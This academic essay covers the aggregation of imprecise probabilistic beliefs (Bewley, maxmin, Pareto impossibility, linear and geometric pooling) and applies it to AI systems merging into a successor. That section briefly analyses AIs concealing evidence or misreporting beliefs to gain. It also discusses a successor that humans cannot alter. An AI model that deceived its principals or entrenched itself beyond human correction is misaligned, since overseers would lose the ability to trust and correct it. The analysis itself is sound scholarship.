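An act then has one expected utility for each prior, so the agent needs a rule for comparing acts. Under Bewley's rule, which Ann and Bob used in the earlier example, the agent ranks two acts only if one has at least as high an expected utility as the other under every prior. Under the maxmin rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, the agent scores each act by its lowest expected utility and chooses the act with the highest score.

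The table applies both rules to a merged agent with equal weights and the range from 0.2 to 0.8. A's asset pays A the whole unit if E occurs and nothing otherwise, and B's asset pays B the whole unit if E does not occur.

| Choice | Expected total utility | Bewley's rule | Maxmin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| half each, or the bet on E | 1.41 or 1 | half each | half each |
| A's asset, or B's asset | p or 1 − p | no ranking | indifferent (0.2 each) |
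| A's asset, or a fair coin toss between the two assets | p or 0.5 | no ranking | the coin toss |

The first row shows that the merged agent can violate the Pareto condition even with a set of priors. It prefers the even split under every prior, yet both parties prefer the bet. Changing the weights does not help, because for any weights, the merged agent's preferred division is the same under every prior.

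### When the parties' own beliefs are imprecise

Giving the merged agent a set of priors is more useful if the parties have sets too. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) imagine the French and British governments assessing a European climate policy. The French think the probability of 4°C of warming could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent, and the British think it could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent. The European Commission has to decide which probabilities to use.

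Everyone in their model follows Bewley's rule. Their Pareto condition requires the merged agent to judge f at least as good as g whenever every party does. If the parties' utilities are affinely independent, this condition holds if and only if there are weights aᵢ, none negative and not all zero, such that

u₀(x) = Σ aᵢ · uᵢ(x), up to a constant

P₀ is contained in Pᵢ for every party i with aᵢ > 0

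P₀ is the merged agent's set of priors, and Pᵢ is party i's. The Commission may use only probabilities that both governments consider plausible, which are those from 40 to 50 per cent.

To see why, suppose A considers probabilities from 0.4 to 0.8 plausible for E, and B considers those from 0.2 to 0.6 plausible. Suppose also that the merged agent gives A some weight but includes 0.3 in its set. Now consider two options that both give B nothing. The first gives A a quarter of the unit if E occurs, and the second gives A the same amount with a 0.35 chance on a roulette wheel. A prefers the first under every prior it considers plausible, and B is indifferent. The merged agent should agree with A, but the second is better under the prior of 0.3. Kensei Nakamura's *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* uses the separating hyperplane theorem to construct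 such an act for any number of states. Conversely, if f is at least as good as g for every party under every prior they share, any weighted sum of their utilities is at least as high for f as for g under those priors.

With these overlapping ranges, A and B no longer both prefer the bet to the even split. The earlier result about no-betting Pareto implies that two parties who share a plausible prior can't both prefer a bet to a fixed division of the whole unit. Nakamura notes that economists studying speculative trade had already found the same condition. When total wealth carries no risk, fixed allocations are efficient if and only if all the traders share a plausible prior.

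The merged agent's set of priors was supposed to represent the parties' disagreement, but the theorem implies that under the full Pareto condition, greater disagreement makes the set smaller. If each party has a single prior and the priors differ, the parties have no prior in common, and the merged agent must copy one party. Danan and colleagues prove that it must then have a single prior, although their model allows it a set. Mongin's impossibility therefore does not depend on requiring the merged agent to have a single prior.

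A party with a single prior and a positive weight also imposes that prior on everyone else. If B claimed to be sure that the probability of E is exactly 0.45, the merged agent would have to use 0.45. Parties could therefore gain by exaggerating their confidence, as long as their claims stay within the others' ranges. Danan and colleagues expect overlapping ranges when the parties have seen different but consistent pieces of evidence, or when they share a model that none of them fully trusts.

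### Agreement about outcomes

If the parties share no plausible prior, Danan and colleagues restrict the Pareto condition to common-taste acts. An act is common-taste if all the parties have the same utility function, up to scale and zero point, over its possible outcomes and their mixtures. One example is an act that gives A and B either a quarter each or nothing. The bet on E is not a common-taste act, because A and B rank its outcomes in opposite order.

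They assume only that all the parties strictly prefer some outcome to some other outcome. The merged utility must again be a weighted sum with no negative weights, but the merged agent may now use any prior that is a weighted average of priors the parties consider plausible. The Commission could use any probabilities from 10 to 60 per cent. It could still do so if the French range shrank to 10 to 30 per cent, because averages of the two governments' probabilities would cover the gap between their ranges.

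In the split case, the choices between E and the roulette wheel again limit the merged agent to probabilities for E from 0.2 to 0.8. It can use the whole range, part of it or a single number. If it uses a single number, its prior is a linear pool, as under the restricted Pareto condition.

The common-taste condition has the same weakness as linear pooling in Mongin's urn example. When both parties give an even number probability 0.1, the merged agent's set contains only 0.1, although an even number is certain. A set of averages represents disagreement between the parties but not the possibility that they are all wrong in the same direction.

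Alon and Gayer (2016), in *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors*, reach a similar result for a merged agent that follows the maxmin rule. Their parties satisfy Savage's axioms, so each has one prior and one utility function, and only the merged agent has a set of priors. They replace the Pareto condition with two weaker conditions, Lottery Pareto and Likelihood Pareto. Together these hold exactly when the merged utility is a weighted average of the parties' utilities and every prior in the merged set is a weighted average of the parties' priors. Danan and colleagues describe this as a characterisation of Gayer's strict rule for trades, under which every party must gain according to every party's beliefs.

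The limit on priors prevents the merged agent from being more uncertain than the parties' disagreement warrants. Suppose it considered every probability from 0.1 to 0.9 plausible for E. Under the maxmin rule, it would value a bet that gives A and B a quarter each if E occurs as if E had a 0.1 chance. It would therefore prefer a 0.15 chance of the same prize on the wheel, even though A and B would both prefer the bet on E.

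Alon and Gayer's two conditions still allow the merged agent to ignore some of the parties' beliefs, which can affect its choice between the two assets. If it uses only the range from 0.4 to 0.8, it values A's asset at 0.4 and B's at 0.2, so this range favours A. If it uses the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8, it values both at 0.2. Li (2022) explains in *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion* that Alon and Gayer need a third condition, Social Ambiguity Avoidance, to ensure that the merged agent uses every average of the parties' beliefs.

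Li obtains the whole range from a single condition. The merged agent must prefer f to g if, under some reasonable belief, g is worse for every party than f is under any reasonable belief. In the split case, suppose f gives A and B a quarter each with a 0.25 chance on the wheel, and g gives them a quarter each if E occurs. B gives E a probability of only 0.2, so the merged agent must prefer f, even though A gives E a probability of 0.8.

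This rule is very cautious. When the parties want the same outcome, a maxmin agent that uses every average adopts the most pessimistic party's estimate. If 99 parties thought a project had a 0.8 chance of success and one thought it had a 0.01 chance, the agent would use 0.01. A linear pool with equal weights would give about 0.79. The set shows which beliefs the parties hold but not how many hold each one.

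### Parties who judge by the worst case

Letting the parties follow the maxmin rule, as well as the merged agent, makes the impossibility worse. Suppose A and B have identical beliefs: both consider every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible for E, and each judges an act by the prior that is worst for it. Each then values the bet on E at 0.2. Each would rather receive 0.09 of the unit for certain, which is worth 0.3, even though giving both of them this amount wastes 82 per cent of the unit.

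A merged agent with equal weights gets a total utility of 1 from the bet and 0.6 from the wasteful division, whether or not E occurs. It must either override A and B's shared preference for the wasteful division or choose an act that it considers worse in every state. If A and B followed Bewley's rule instead, neither would rank the two acts, because the bet's expected utility ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and the Pareto condition would not apply. Under the maxmin rule, both prefer the wasteful division because each gives as much weight as its priors allow to the state in which it loses the bet, and A and B lose in opposite states.

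*Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber 2015) proves that the problem is general. It considers agents who rank all acts consistently and continuously, maximise expected utility when the odds are known, and prefer an act that gives them something better in every state. This class covers expected utility, maxmin and most other models of choice with uncertain probabilities. If the parties' utilities are affinely independent and the merged agent belongs to the same class, strong Pareto can hold only if everyone maximises expected utility with the same prior.

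Two earlier results led up to this. Zuber reports that Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi showed in 2006 that, when parties hold different beliefs, the Pareto condition conflicts with eventwise monotonicity in Savage's framework, even without expected utility. Eventwise monotonicity requires that replacing an outcome with a better one on some event improves an act. In 2008, Thibault Gajdos, Jean-Marc Tallon and Jean-Christophe Vergnaud considered a narrower class of preferences than Zuber's and found that identical beliefs are not enough, because everyone must also be neutral towards uncertainty about the probabilities.

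Zuber adds that state-dependent utility, which allowed Mongin's merged agent to satisfy the Pareto condition, does not help if the parties depart from expected utility. The merged agent could still add up the parties' worst-case values, but in the example it would then choose the wasteful division. A consistent merger is possible if all the parties rank outcomes the same way, but then they have no conflict of interest to settle.

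Nakamura asks whether a more graded kind of uncertainty would help. Under Bewley's rule a prior is either plausible or not. In his model, each agent instead has a function c that measures how implausible it finds each prior, with c(p) = 0 for the most plausible ones. The agent judges f at least as good as g if and only if, for every prior p,

Σ p(s) · u(f(s)) + c(p) ≥ Σ p(s) · u(g(s))

An implausible prior can therefore block a judgement only if g is better than f by a wide margin under that prior. Nakamura shows that if the parties' utilities are independent, the Pareto condition requires c₀(p) ≥ aᵢ · cᵢ(p) for every party i and every prior p. Since c₀ must be zero for some prior, all parties with positive weight must share a most plausible prior.

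This applies even to agents who almost agree. Suppose A's function is (p − 0.50)² and B's is (p − 0.51)², where p is the probability of E. Their most plausible priors differ, so the merged agent must ignore one of the two agents. Nakamura does not require agents to have transitive preferences, so dropping transitivity does not remove the impossibility. He leaves open whether some reasonable weakening of the Pareto condition would. Restricting that condition to common-taste acts does not work well here, because doubling an agent's utility function also doubles its c, so beliefs and tastes cannot be cleanly separated.

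### When every party withholds judgement

Withholding judgement can be informative. Kurata and Nakamura's Pareto* condition is based on this idea. It requires that if no party judges f at least as good as g, the merged agent doesn't either. Ann and Bob's merged agent violated this condition. For parties who can rank everything, Pareto* is the same as weak Pareto. For parties who follow Bewley's rule, it also covers cases in which some or all of them withhold judgement.

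Under full Pareto, the merged agent's set may contain only priors that every party with positive weight considers plausible, while under Pareto* it must contain every prior that any such party considers plausible. The merged agent can satisfy both conditions only if all these parties have the same set and it adopts that set.

Even a common set is not enough if it contains more than one prior. Suppose A and B both consider every probability of E from 0.4 to 0.6 plausible. They can split a unit equally or take a small bet that gives A 0.6 of the unit if E occurs and 0.4 if it does not, with B receiving the rest.

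| | Half each | Small bet |
|---|---|---|
| A's expected utility if E has a probability of 0.6 | 0.707 | 0.718 |
| B's expected utility if E has a probability of 0.4 | 0.707 | 0.718 |
| Total utility in either state | 1.414 | 1.407 |

Each party has a plausible prior under which the bet is better, so Pareto* forbids the merged agent to judge half each at least as good as the bet. With equal weights, the merged agent still judges it at least as good, as in Ann and Bob's example. If the range of priors is narrower, a smaller bet produces the same conflict. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if the utilities are independent, the merged agent can satisfy both conditions and count every party only if all the parties have the same single prior. Otherwise it must ignore at least one party, and if the parties it would count have more than one prior each, it must copy just one of those parties.

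Since A and B hesitate for opposite reasons, as Ann and Bob did, the natural remedy is to restrict Pareto* to common-taste acts as well. Kurata and Nakamura show that, under this version, if one picks a plausible prior from each party, the merged set must contain some weighted average of those priors. This condition limits how small the merged set can be, and it is always compatible with the common-taste condition of Danan and colleagues, which limits how large the set can be.

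To see what the lower limit adds, suppose a reform is worth 30 to both Ann and Bob in a good state and −70 in a bad one, and the status quo is worth 0. Ann thinks the probability of the good state could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, and Bob thinks it could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.3. The upper limit alone allows a merged agent with the single prior 0.8, which values the reform at 10 and adopts it. But neither politician can judge the reform at least as good as the status quo, since it is worth −10 to Ann at a probability of 0.6 and at most −40 to Bob at any probability he considers plausible. The lower limit excludes this agent by requiring at least one prior between 0.3 and 0.6.

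A merged agent with the single prior 0.5 satisfies both limits here and in the original split case. So even these conditions do not require a set of priors when the parties disagree completely, though they do when the parties' ranges overlap. If A's range is 0.4 to 0.8 and B's is 0.2 to 0.6, the merged agent must include every probability from 0.4 to 0.6, since both parties consider all of them plausible. Full Pareto allows nothing outside that range, so the two requirements together make the merged set exactly 0.4 to 0.6.

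Merging is easier when the parties are unsure about their tastes than when they are unsure about the facts. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study parties who know the odds but are unsure what they want, so each has a set of utility functions. Pareto* then requires that for every way of choosing one utility function from each party's set, the merged agent's set contains a weighted sum of the chosen functions. No party has to be a dictator, and the merged agent must keep any utility function that all the parties share.

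### The cost of indecision

An agent that follows Bewley's rule may be unable to rank the options it faces. In the split case, it cannot rank A's asset against B's. This is different from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer either asset once it was slightly improved. Suppose an improved version of A's asset also gives A 0.01 of the unit if E does not occur. The merged agent still cannot rank it against B's asset. If it treats unranked acts as interchangeable, it may swap the improved asset for B's, and then B's for the original version of A's. It then holds an asset that is worse under every prior than the one it started with.

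The agent can avoid this by remembering its earlier choices, or by completing its ranking. Danan and colleagues show that any completion that is transitive and satisfies a mild continuity condition scores acts by

V(f) = α(f) · (lowest expected utility of f) + (1 − α(f)) · (highest expected utility of f)

where α(f) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures caution and can vary from act to act. Setting α to 1 everywhere gives the maxmin rule. With a suitable choice of α, the agent ranks acts exactly as if it had a single prior from its set. The set therefore postpones the question of which prior to use and restricts the answer, but an agent that has to choose between the two assets still needs some way to break the tie. Completing the ranking can also conflict with the common-taste version of Pareto*. If neither party can rank two common-taste acts, the merged agent must leave them unranked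 too.

### Learning with a set of priors

The usual way to update a set is to apply Bayes' rule to each prior separately. This solves one problem with linear pooling, because neither party can gain by changing the date of the merger. In the earlier example, where A gives H a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1, the evidence moves the range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.31–0.97, whether the parties merge before or after seeing it. Updating shifts the weights in each average, but the set already contains the averages for all weights. As more shared evidence of this kind arrives, the range narrows, and the agent can rank many acts that it could not rank before.

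But evidence can also widen a range, which statisticians call dilation. Suppose A and B toss a fair coin that both consider independent of E. The merged agent then learns only whether the coin and E match. They match if the coin lands heads and E is true, or if it lands tails and E is false. If p is the probability of E, the probability of heads is p after a match and 1 − p after a mismatch. The merged agent started with a probability of 0.5 for heads, but because p ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, its probability for heads now has that same range in either case.

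Suppose a maxmin agent can choose between giving A and B a quarter each if the coin lands heads and giving them a quarter each with a 0.4 chance on a roulette wheel. Before learning whether there is a match, it prefers the coin. After learning either answer, it values the coin as if heads had a 0.2 chance and switches to the wheel. Because it knows in advance that it will switch, it would pay to avoid the information. A and B each have a single prior and don't have this problem, since A would switch only after a mismatch and B only after a match.

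The maxmin agent can avoid the reversal by choosing a complete plan before it learns anything and then following it, even though it prefers the wheel after updating its priors. An agent that follows Bewley's rule can stick with its original choice of the coin without acting against its updated judgement, because it can no longer rank the coin against the wheel once it has the information.

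## Which beliefs a merged AI successor should hold

Companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. In *trade or merge?*, a message to the mailing list SL4, Dai (2008) suggested that AI systems would often find merging more attractive. In such a merger, two AIs build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and give it all their information and assets. A merged company has to keep supervising the people who run it, whereas the two AIs would only have to check, while building the successor, that it will pursue the agreed goal. Dai thinks this is much easier than verifying an existing AI's code. If he is right, a whole society of AIs might merge into one. A similar question arises when one AI acts for two people or organisations, which the literature calls its principals.

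In a note at the end of the message, Dai adds that the successor would also use a linear combination of the two priors. By Mongin's theorem, such a successor will sometimes reject an option that both AIs prefer. Less than two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) described such a case. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. The contents are worth 3, and each attempt to open it costs a dollar, which an AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2. Each AI is 90 per cent sure it knows the combination, but their priors differ, so their guesses do too. If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they merge and average their priors, the successor gives each guess a probability of 0.45. An attempt is then worth only 1.35, so the successor does not try to open the safe. Both AIs foresee this and refuse to merge.

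Dai concludes that standard decision theory was made for individuals and that AIs representing groups may need a broader notion of rationality. One could also compare the safe to the duel, though Dai does not. Trying a combination is worthwhile only if its probability of being right is above 2/3, and two different combinations cannot both be that likely. If each AI keeps what it wins, each expects the other to waste its dollar. Their shared preference for staying apart is therefore spurious in Mongin's sense, but it still prevents the merger because nobody can force them to merge.

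A later forum post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, argues that AIs that merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. It does not discuss differing beliefs. Critics doubted that advanced AIs will have explicit utility functions to combine. Defenders replied that AIs could still negotiate and build a successor with compromise values. In a related thread, one commenter doubted that two AIs would agree on any weighted sum of utilities, but later largely withdrew the doubt for AIs that share the same priors and can reason without limit.

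### When the parties share a prior

Copies of one AI system are the clearest example of parties with a shared prior. Suppose two copies, A and B, both start with a probability of 0.5 for E. A then sees evidence that is four times as likely if E occurs as if it does not, and B sees independent evidence that points just as strongly the other way. Their probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, as in the split case, and both want the bet on E. If they show each other their evidence, it cancels out and both return to 0.5. The bet is then worth 0.5 to each, less than the 0.71 that half the unit is worth, so neither wants to bet.

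The successor can therefore start from the original prior, update it on everything either copy has seen, and maximise a weighted sum of utilities. Harsanyi's theorem, rather than Mongin's, applies once the copies have shared their evidence.

This is an inference from the theory, and pooling may be harder in practice. Further training changes a copy's parameters, and nobody can simply read from them what the copy has seen. One copy may also have thought about the same evidence for longer. In an interview with the podcast host Filan (2020), Critch pointed out that people and computers change their beliefs just by thinking, so the copies might have to share their reasoning as well. The copies might also be dishonest. If the successor will choose between an asset that pays A if E occurs and one that pays B if E does not occur, A gains by concealing evidence against E.

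Some AI systems are not allowed to pool all their users' information. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models an assistant whose users each have a utility function, a level of authority and private information. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, subject to rules about whose requests take precedence and what it may reveal to whom. Users can have different information in this model, but they have no priors of their own. Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models on conflicting instructions, access to private data and scheduling meetings. The language models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users disagreed, and they leaked more private information as conversations went on. The tests measured compliance with explicit rules, and Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of combining preferences to later work.

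Other recent work also describes principals mainly by what they want. The review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) defines a principal as a user whose objectives, instructions, authority or resources the assistant should represent or act upon. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats alignment as a negotiation among principals whose values may conflict. Critch told Filan in 2020 that individual researchers were interested in his result but that there had been no wave of follow-up work. Little has been written about AIs with different priors, and the comparison below is inference wherever it cites no source.

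### When the priors differ

If two AIs have shared all their evidence and still give E probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, Mongin's theorem applies. Whether they agree to merge depends on what they could get without merging. Suppose each owns half the unit and they could bet on E by contract, which would give each an expected utility of 0.825. A successor with a single prior and equal weights gives each half for certain, for a utility of 0.707. To match the contract, the merger would have to increase the total from 1 unit to 1.36, for instance by saving the cost of negotiating and enforcing contracts. If their probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, an increase of 0.04 per cent would be enough. A successor that violates the Pareto condition can therefore still attract both parties if their priors are close or merging saves a lot.

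| The successor's beliefs | Would both parties sign? | Consistent as evidence arrives? | Could someone defend them? | Can a party gain by misreporting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's prior | B would want compensation | yes | A could | A can |
| linear pool | if merging saves enough | yes, after a single merger | yes, as a compromise | yes |
| geometric pool | if merging saves enough | yes, even with later mergers | depends on how the states are described | yes |
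| fresh prior | if both trust the method | yes | yes, if the method has a good record | not if the method ignores their reports |
| set of priors | if they also agree on a tie-breaking rule | depends on the decision rule | yes, as a record of disagreement | yes |
| no single prior, shifting weights | yes, with suitable starting weights | yes | it has no single belief to defend | yes |

With A's prior and equal weights on utilities, the successor would choose A's asset over B's. B could demand more weight in return, but the successor would choose B's asset only if B's weight were more than four times A's. It would then give B more than 16/17 of any riskless unit it divided between them, which A would be unlikely to accept. B might accept A's prior if A had a good enough record of past predictions, but B would then have changed its own beliefs.

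An equal linear pool is easier to defend because the defence does not require knowing who is right. If we score forecasts by their squared error, counting E as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not, the pool never does worse than the parties do on average. If E occurs, A's error is 0.04 and B's is 0.64, an average of 0.34, while the pool's forecast of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. If E does not occur, A's and B's errors swap, and the average and the pool's error stay the same.

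The weakness of linear pooling is that its result depends on whether agents merge before or after seeing evidence, which matters if AIs join one after another, as they might in Dai's society. Suppose A gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.9, while B and C each give it 0.1. All three then see evidence that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true. If they merge with equal weights before the evidence, the successor ends up with a probability of 0.70. If A and B merge with equal weights before the evidence and C joins afterward with a third of the weight, it ends up with 0.64. Geometric pooling gives 0.66 in both cases.

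But geometric pooling gives a strange answer about Dai's safe. Suppose the lock has a million combinations, and each AI spreads its remaining 10 per cent evenly over the combinations it did not guess. Each then considers the other's guess almost impossible. The geometric pool gives each guess a probability of only 0.3 per cent, and gives a probability of 99.4 per cent to both being wrong, although each AI puts that at 10 per cent. A linear pool keeps it at 10 per cent.

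Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, find a different advantage in geometric pooling. They model a neural network as a group of agents, each represented by a probability distribution over outcomes. Each agent values an outcome at the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, and it benefits from joining the group if its average value is higher under the group's distribution than under its own. With a linear pool, one member can gain only if another loses. The same is true of two agents who pool geometrically over two outcomes, but with three or more outcomes, geometric pooling can benefit everyone.

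Suppose A gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001, and B gives them 0.7, 0.001 and 0.299. The geometric pool gives the first outcome a probability of 0.95, and each agent's average value rises from −0.62 to −0.53. In this model, a distribution represents what an agent wants as well as what it expects, so both agents gain when the outcome they both favour becomes likelier. If the numbers are only factual beliefs, two parties who still agree on 0.7 after sharing all their evidence have no reason to move to 0.95.

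A fresh prior might come from whichever method of prediction has done best on past questions. The parties can accept it without believing it if more evidence will arrive. Suppose the successor starts at 0.5 and, before choosing an asset, sees the result of a test that both parties consider 80 per cent reliable. It chooses A's asset if the test points to E and B's if it does not. Each party expects 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from this, because each expects the evidence to favour its own side. A coin toss between the assets would be worth 0.4 to each. If no more evidence will arrive, the prior determines which asset the successor chooses, and the parties will bargain over the prior as they would over the asset.

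With a set of priors from 0.2 to 0.8, they would instead have to bargain over the rule that breaks ties between the assets.

Critch's machine, which uses each party's own beliefs and shifts the parties' weights as evidence arrives, is the only candidate that follows every preference the parties share without making one of them a dictator. It can also handle later mergers, because Critch notes that his results extend to more parties, combined one after another in any order. The machine's choices differ from those of a linear pool only where the parties' interests differ.

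Even so, Critch does not recommend the rule. He told Filan, "I don't think that's how you should do things." He values Pareto optimality because nobody knows exactly how good each party's alternative to a deal is, so a plan that misses a chance to improve matters risks driving someone away. But he sees a conflict between cooperation and fairness. In his example, he agrees to record the interview on a service that he wrongly believes will protect his privacy. His mistake makes him willing to cooperate, and he then suffers for it.

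Filan replied that the stock market also rewards people who know more and has proved stable. Critch answered that some people have revolted against it, citing Occupy Wall Street, and that it concentrates wealth in institutions that can afford the best predictions. Neither of them mentions that the analogy is limited because investors can choose how much to risk, whereas an AI that merges completely stakes everything it has.

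### Getting honest reports

Most of these candidates require the parties' beliefs as input, and a party can gain by exaggerating. Suppose the successor must choose between A's asset and B's. Honest reports of 0.8 and 0.2 give an equal linear pool of 0.5, which is a tie. If A claims to be certain of E, the pool rises to 0.6 and the successor chooses A's asset. If B then claims to be certain of not-E, the pool returns to 0.5 but no longer contains any information about E. A geometric pool is even more sensitive to extreme claims: if A reports 0.9999 and B still reports 0.2, it rises to 0.98. A set of priors with the maxmin rule has the same problem. If A reports 0.9 instead of 0.8, the value of B's asset falls from 0.2 to 0.1, while the value of A's stays at 0.2.

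In the earlier example, A gained under Critch's rule by understating its confidence in E. Critch adds that, to get a larger starting weight, a party may also exaggerate how well it would do without a deal.

Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, ask which rules remove these temptations. Their rules choose an act from the probabilities and utilities that each party reports. A rule is strategyproof if no party can gain by misreporting either. It is unanimous if it selects the act everyone likes best whenever there is one, which is much weaker than the Pareto condition. If all acts are feasible, any rule with both properties must produce some party's favourite outcome in each state.

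The parties' beliefs can affect who gets their favourite in which state, but only in limited ways. Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, restate the theorem. The rule divides the states into groups and applies one of three arrangements to each group:

- It assigns each state to a party in advance.
- It lets one party pick the likeliest event from a fixed menu and gives the remaining states to a second party.
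- It gives two parties a default assignment, which they swap if both report that they would gain.

In the split case, suppose the default gives A the unit if E does not occur and B the unit if it does. Both prefer to swap, which gives them the original bet, from which each expects 0.8. This is slightly less than the 0.825 each would expect from Critch's policy if both were honest. Neither can gain by lying, because the rule uses only their reports of which event is likelier, and either can keep the default by refusing to swap. But the rule can divide the unit equally within a state only if an equal division is someone's favourite outcome.

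The theorem covers rules that must work for any preferences the parties might have. If everyone knows that A and B each want the unit for themselves, a rule that divides it equally regardless of their reports is also strategyproof.

Panda and Pramanik require honesty to be obviously best, meaning that the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of lying. Only dictatorial rules meet this standard, because a party may not know what the others want. If B's favourite outcome could be either A's best or A's worst, A may do badly by reporting honestly and well by lying. The split case lacks this uncertainty, and the swap meets the standard there because agreeing to it never leaves A worse off than refusing. The stricter standard is meant for participants who have trouble reasoning through every contingency, so it may matter less for AIs than for people.

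AIs might try to inspect one another's beliefs directly, but this would undo part of the advantage Dai saw in merging. If the successor's prior or weights depend on what its predecessors believed, someone has to verify the predecessors as well as the successor.

### Does the agreement still bind after the merger?

If two AIs hand over everything to a successor and shut down, no losing party remains to break the agreement. But their human principals do remain, and one who loses a bet may want the successor to reconsider. Critch, when asked how his research might do harm, described people who sign because the policy looks excellent by their own beliefs, then suffer badly because those beliefs were wrong. The winning side can reply that it would not have signed on other terms.

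Part of the answer depends on whether the loser was well informed and spoke only for itself. To help answer the rest, researchers could have groups of people share an assistant that settles small bets between them, then ask the losers whether they still accept the policy. No such experiment seems to exist.

Whether anyone can alter the successor also matters. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that an AI that humans can shut down or alter seemingly could not merge with one that they can't. If B's principals can alter the successor after a loss, A should expect less from the agreement. If nobody can alter it, the agreement is secure, but nobody can correct mistakes in it.

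### Is a difference in priors evidence of error?

Filan raised with Critch the view that persistent disagreement is irrational, citing Aumann's theorem and Robin Hanson's paper *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*. Critch replied that a common prior is very unrealistic for people, who differ in their genes, cultures and education. He also doubted that people who disagree have common knowledge of their disagreement. In his experience, if they keep talking, they always uncover some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information. This suggests that many apparent differences in priors are differences in evidence or language, which the parties can resolve before they merge.

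Filan suggested that people can also revise their priors by reasoning. Critch accepted this but described it as becoming a different Bayesian agent rather than updating as the same one. If Critch is right, B can reject A's prior without making a mistake by B's own standards.

Developers could investigate why two AIs' beliefs differ, though this proposal is an inference and the tests would be expensive. They could train each system several times from different random starting points. If a system's probability for E varies widely between runs, the number it ended up with is partly an accident, and the system has little reason to insist on it. If the two systems agree once they have trained on the same data, the difference came from their evidence. If they still disagree, the cause is their design, and developers can compare the designs on questions with known answers. If E is unlike anything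 in the record, developers may still know only that at least one system is inaccurate about E, without knowing which one or what to believe instead.

### A contract or an agent with its own view

Critch and Russell apply their result to contracts, treaties and joint ventures as well as robots, and they count anything that follows a policy as an agent. On this view, the successor carries out an agreement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also favours agreement over adding up preferences, but it recommends many systems, each following norms that people have agreed for it, rather than one powerful system aligned with everyone's preferences. If that is feasible, A and B may not need a single successor for everything they own.

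A contract works less well when something happens that neither party foresaw. If both parties gave the successor's observations a probability of zero, Critch's rule reduces both weights to zero and no longer ranks any action above another. An agent with its own broad prior would still have a basis for choosing.

The choice depends on what the successor has to do and for whom. If it mainly divides private goods between two informed parties who can withstand losses, shifting weights are better, with a limit on losses and some check on the reports. If it has to warn others about E, act for people who never signed, or handle events outside both parties' models, it needs beliefs it can defend on the evidence. In that case, a fresh prior with a good record is preferable, or an equal linear pool if no such record exists. Both parties may still refuse to sign, as Dai's AIs did, if they expect to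 do better apart.
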